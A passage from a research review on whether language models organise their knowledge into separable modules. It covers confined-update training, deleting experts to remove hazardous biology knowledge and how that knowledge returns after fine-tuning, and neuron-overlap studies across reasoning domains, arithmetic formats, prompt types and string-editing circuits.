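Suppose three domains have gradients of equal size on a group, with a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.9. The common score is then 0.9 and each domain's score is 0.33 − 0.9 = −0.57, so training moves the group towards the common module. If the gradients are instead at right angles and have sizes 8, 1 and 1, the common score is 0 and the first domain's score is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, so training moves the group towards that domain. The shares then scale the updates, so a group that belongs mostly to mathematics hardly changes in response to legal text.

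Meng and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on six artificial tasks and fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on six kinds of text. They removed each domain's module by subtracting its share of every group. The table gives the average rise in loss for these models and for models in which they fixed the shares at random.

| Model | Own domain | Other domains | Own domain, random shares | Other domains, random shares |
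|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0.190 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.166 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

This is good evidence of specialisation in dense models, and the specialisation did not reduce performance. CORTEX beat the best competing method in nine of 12 comparisons on standard tests of the Qwen models. The random models are an imperfect control because they were already less accurate, especially the smallest. But Meng and colleagues also shuffled the learned shares while removing the same total size of weights, and the learned shares were more selective than the shuffled ones.

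The common module also helped the other modules specialise. Without it, the small model solved 95.6% of the artificial problems instead of 97.6%, and its modules were less selective in all six domains. Perhaps weights that several domains need then have to go into one domain's module, where deleting them harms the other domains.

The modules are selective but hold only a small part of each ability. A rise in loss of 0.16 means the model gives the correct next token about 15% less probability on average. A Qwen model without its mathematics module still predicts mathematical text fairly well, as expected, since it had learned mathematics before the researchers assigned any weights. The main experiments do not test how quickly a model relearns what it lost.

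### What deletion leaves behind

An October 2026 experiment shows how misleading an ablation can be. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge within already trained mixture-of-experts models. They added eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that the model used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. In further training, hazardous text updated only the new experts and ordinary text only the old ones, while extra losses steered each kind of text to its own experts. They then deleted the new experts and cleaned up what remained with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on unwanted text in a random direction.

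They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The scores for a Qwen3.5 model were:

| Version of the model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 |
| New experts deleted, then cleaned | 32.4 |
| Cleaned, with the new experts put back | 80.8 |
| Cleaned, then fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0 |
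| Cleaned, fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8 |

Deleting the new experts before the cleaning left about two thirds of the original score above chance, so the old experts and the attention layers still had much of the knowledge. The cleaning only suppressed that knowledge. The 48-point gap between the cleaned model with and without the new experts therefore overstates how much of the knowledge was in those experts. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions brought the suppressed knowledge back almost exactly to the earlier level, even though the researchers had removed the life-science material from the instructions.

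The deletion did have an effect. In a second model, deleting the same number of old experts at random hardly changed the score. When the researchers applied the same cleaning to the original Qwen3.5 model without moving or deleting anything, fine-tuning raised its score to 78.8% rather than 63.0%. The 42.8% figure that Jin and colleagues emphasise applies to a developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it. People who download the released model do not have the new experts, so their own fine-tuning is closer to the case that ended at 63.0%.

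Methods that confine updates from the start of training do better on this kind of test. In the Wikipedia experiment, several models were fine-tuned on a mixture of biology and other articles until their biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed 13 million biology tokens, while the model with its biology region deleted needed 92 million. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without the neighbouring subjects as well needed 92 million.

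A model can always relearn what was deleted, so a slow recovery means little without the filtered models, which show how long learning takes for a model that never saw the data. The masked model recovered slowly partly because it was slightly worse in general. When the researchers compared it with less-trained filtered models that matched its general loss, its later progress was about the same as that of the model trained without biology articles. So the deleted region probably held nearly everything the biology articles had taught the network, though not what it had learned about biology from other articles. The researchers also expect that the masked model, like a filtered model, could still use biological information supplied in a prompt.

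## What is found in networks trained without these pressures

Deleting a module from a model trained with confined updates harms performance on one subject more than on others. Deleting well-chosen neurons from an ordinary language model, meaning one trained without modularity penalties, experts or masked gradients, can have the same effect. Researchers therefore need to know how ordinary models are organised before they credit a training method with the result. Ordinary models are still subject to some training pressures, because they learn from extremely varied text and most developers use weight decay.

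### Four domains in six language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, examined six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language (such as matching a verb to its subject), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and social reasoning (such as how a person feels).

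Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers scored every neuron in the feedforward blocks:

importance = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the neuron affects the model's preference for the right answer. The product estimates how much that preference would change if the neuron took its value from the other version. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 per model.

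The overlap between two tasks' top neurons, measured as for circuits, averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. This means a task shared about 23% of its top neurons with another task in its domain and about 6% with a task outside it. Two random sets would share 0.1%. The domains are therefore only partly separate, and most of the top neurons differ from task to task even within a domain.

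The researchers then took the top neurons for one task and disrupted them while the model worked on another. They gave these neurons the values they would have had on the alternative version of the second task's problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. (Averaging the six models' separate results gives 23.5 and 2.7.)

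| Neurons disrupted | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

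Language shows a clear double dissociation, because disrupting the other domains' neurons lowered performance on the language tasks by only 0.4 points. For social reasoning, the difference between domains was not statistically significant. Formal reasoning heavily influences the overall average because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points.

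### How far the separation goes

Substituting activations from a problem with a different answer removes information and also pushes the model towards that answer. In one Qwen model, Han and colleagues instead replaced the neurons' activations with their averages. The loss within the domain fell from 19.6 to 6.2 points for language, from 32.9 to 8.0 for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Losses in other domains were about 0.6 points. The neurons still affected their own domain more than others, but they matter less than the substitution results suggest.

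Specialisation also weakens as the sets of neurons grow. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Random sets of that size would overlap by only 2.6%, so chance explains little of the overlap between domains. Disrupting the top 5% in the Qwen model lowered performance by 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 points in other domains. The most important neurons are therefore fairly specialised, while many of the less important ones serve several domains.

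The importance score probably makes the domains look more separate than they are. A neuron with the same activation on both versions of a problem scores zero, even if the model depends on it. For example, a neuron that detects that a problem is addition would respond equally to 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The score therefore favours neurons that carry the details of a particular problem and leaves out more general ones that many tasks might share. This may help to reconcile the result with the work of Li and Subramani, who found separate neurons for different tasks but largely the same attention heads and feedforward blocks.

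### Wording as a rival explanation

Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. The neurons could be responding to the template or the vocabulary instead of doing physical reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this by sorting the tasks into four groups, either by the overlap of their neurons or by the similarity of their prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups based on neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78. The best measure of prompt similarity, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for sentence similarity, but the effect was only about a third as large as when they controlled for simpler measures of vocabulary. Wording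 therefore seems to explain part of the pattern, but not all of it.

The smallest GPT-2 handles the language tasks well but fails at the reasoning tasks. In the same analysis, its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is evidence that the datasets alone do not create the pattern, but the control is limited. GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so the method had no correct behaviour to trace.

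Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) studied connections instead of neurons and found less overlap among language tasks. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, they compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and five tested its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Circuits from the two groups overlapped little, but so did the circuits for different grammatical tasks. The groups separated only when the researchers tested circuits on one another's tasks, where circuits worked better on other tasks from their own group than on tasks from the other group. Language tasks may therefore share mechanisms without sharing one set of connections. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* similarly describes distinct clusters of modules but no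 highly localised skills.

### The same sum in symbols, code and words

Differences between domains are weak evidence of whether a model has one adder or several. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for the neurons that three Llama models use for whole-number arithmetic. They wrote each problem as a symbolic expression, as Python code and as a word problem. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, measured at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

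The overlap between all three formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and declined as more were included. Domains showed the opposite pattern, overlapping least among the highest-ranked neurons. Both patterns make sense if the highest-ranked neurons mostly carry out the operation, since the three formats share an operation and the domains usually do not. The two studies used different models and ranking methods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

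Replacing the shared neurons' activations with averages sharply reduced performance on all the formats, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, performance was almost fully preserved when a few hundred shared neurons per layer were kept and the activations of the other feedforward neurons in the later layers were replaced with averages. The attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact throughout.

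Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. They conclude that the failures came mostly from different activity in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

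But both attempts used the same numbers, so the copied activations could have contained the answer. In the largest of the three models, the activations were copied from the 16th layer onwards, and a simple readout could identify the answer in most cases from the 19th. Copying them might therefore repair a failed attempt even if the two formats had calculated the sum separately in earlier layers. The experiment is good evidence that the formats share neurons that express the answer, but weaker evidence that they share the whole calculation.

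The shared neurons' roles also varied somewhat across formats. The researchers classified each neuron by the arithmetic patterns it responded to, such as results within a certain range. Only 30.6% had exactly the same classification in all three formats, although the classifications for any two formats overlapped by 0.75 on average.

These models shared more than the small networks of Csordás and colleagues, which learned addition separately for each pair of inputs and outputs. One likely reason is that all three formats end with the answer as a single token from the same vocabulary. How the numbers reach the calculation may still differ between formats. Naganna and colleagues cite Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), who found that the attention connections that carry numbers to the last position in plain arithmetic did not work for word problems or code.

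### One task, two kinds of prompt

A user can ask for a capital city by describing the task ("The capital city of Japan is") or by giving examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that represent the task itself in both kinds of prompt. They translated each head's output into the words it would make more likely. Some heads produced words such as "cities" on capital-city prompts, and some produced "opposite" on antonym prompts. The researchers called these lexical task heads.

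In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, instruction prompts and example prompts shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks. Copying the heads' average outputs into a prompt that contained only "Japan:" improved accuracy by similar amounts whether the outputs came from instructions or examples. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

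One attention head produced words about cities when asked for a capital and words about companies when asked for a product's maker. Ablating that head could harm both tasks and make them seem to rely on the same computation, even though the head sends a different signal for each. As in the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues, the tasks are separated more by directions of activity than by individual parts.

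In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite, that instructions and examples use mostly different heads. They selected heads by their effect on the answer, not by the words in the heads' output. Both findings can be true of the same model, because some heads may name the task in any kind of prompt while others depend on how the user presents it. Activating the lexical task heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so other mechanisms must often contribute much of the performance.

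### Ten ways to edit a string

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) compare string-editing operations instead of formats. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They then trained a mask for each operation to keep as few neuron activations as possible while preserving the model's output.

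Most pairs of the ten circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. But the largest circuit kept 39% of the activations, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by 0.24. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting, which all rearrange symbols, overlapped more, by 0.36 to 0.42.

Overlap also failed to predict which circuits could perform one another's tasks. The three rearranging circuits did relatively poorly on one another's tasks despite their high overlap. The swapping circuit could copy a string, but the copying circuit could not swap. Over the whole output, the copying circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on swapping fairly well, scoring 0.64 out of 1, because most symbols stay in place. At the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols, it scored 0.01. A test that averages over the whole output can therefore make a circuit seem to perform another operation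 when it performs only its own.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that appeared in either. Neither the repeating circuit nor the reversing circuit could copy a string and then repeat its last symbol, but together they did so 78% of the time. This suggests that the circuits contain reusable parts. But a larger circuit can also do more just because it keeps more of the network, so a fair comparison would add a random set of activations of the same size.

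### Shared at one level, local at another

Whether a network looks modular can depend on whether we compare whole tasks or the skills they use. Suppose a network has 100 neurons for reading words, 100 for reading symbols, 100 for adding and 100 for judging emotions. A word problem uses the word-reading and adding neurons, a symbolic sum uses the symbol-reading and adding neurons, and a story about feelings uses the word-reading and emotion-judging neurons.

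The word problem and the symbolic sum share 100 of the 300 neurons that either one uses, so their overlap is 0.33. The word problem's overlap with the emotional story is also 0.33. In the early layers, the word problem uses the same neurons as the story and shares none with the symbolic sum. In the later layers, where the model adds or judges, the word problem and the symbolic sum use the same neurons, and the story uses different ones. The later layers therefore share neurons between formats of one operation and use separate neurons for different domains, but a single overlap score for the whole network would hide this.

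Real models are less neatly organized, so a claim that a model shares its parts across tasks needs to specify which tasks and layers it covers. Han and colleagues found language neurons in both early and later layers, while neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were concentrated in the middle and later layers. Naganna and colleagues looked only at later layers, where sharing between formats is most likely.

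### What finished models cannot reveal

None of these studies compares two models that differ in only one training choice. The pattern of which tasks share neurons was very similar across the six large models, but all six are transformers trained on varied text and then tuned to follow instructions. The similarity shows that the pattern is repeatable, but not whether the variety of the data, the scale, the architecture or the fine-tuning produced it. Han and colleagues cite evidence that instruction tuning leaves most circuits intact, which makes fine-tuning a less likely cause. The comparison with GPT-2 cannot separate the other possible causes, because GPT-2 is much smaller and was also trained on different data.

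Han and colleagues propose that separation keeps different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another. A detective story, for example, can require a model to track motives, physical evidence and logical deductions at once. They also argue that specialisation does not require the energy costs that brains face, because a language model's loss does not penalise active neurons. The second argument is stronger, since one clear case of specialisation without such a cost is enough to support it. They did not test the first by varying the amount of interference. Researchers could do so by training one model on documents that mix several kinds of reasoning and an identical model on the same passages, rearranged so that each document contains only one kind. If the need to reason in several ways at once drives the separation, the first model's neurons should be more separate.

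A finished model also does not show how its organisation developed. Gibson and colleagues followed small transformers through training and found that some learned a general rule and later replaced it with memorised answers. Repeating Han and colleagues' measurements on copies saved during training would show whether the domains separate as the model learns to reason or only afterwards. If they separated only after accuracy had levelled off, the separation could not have been necessary for learning the tasks.
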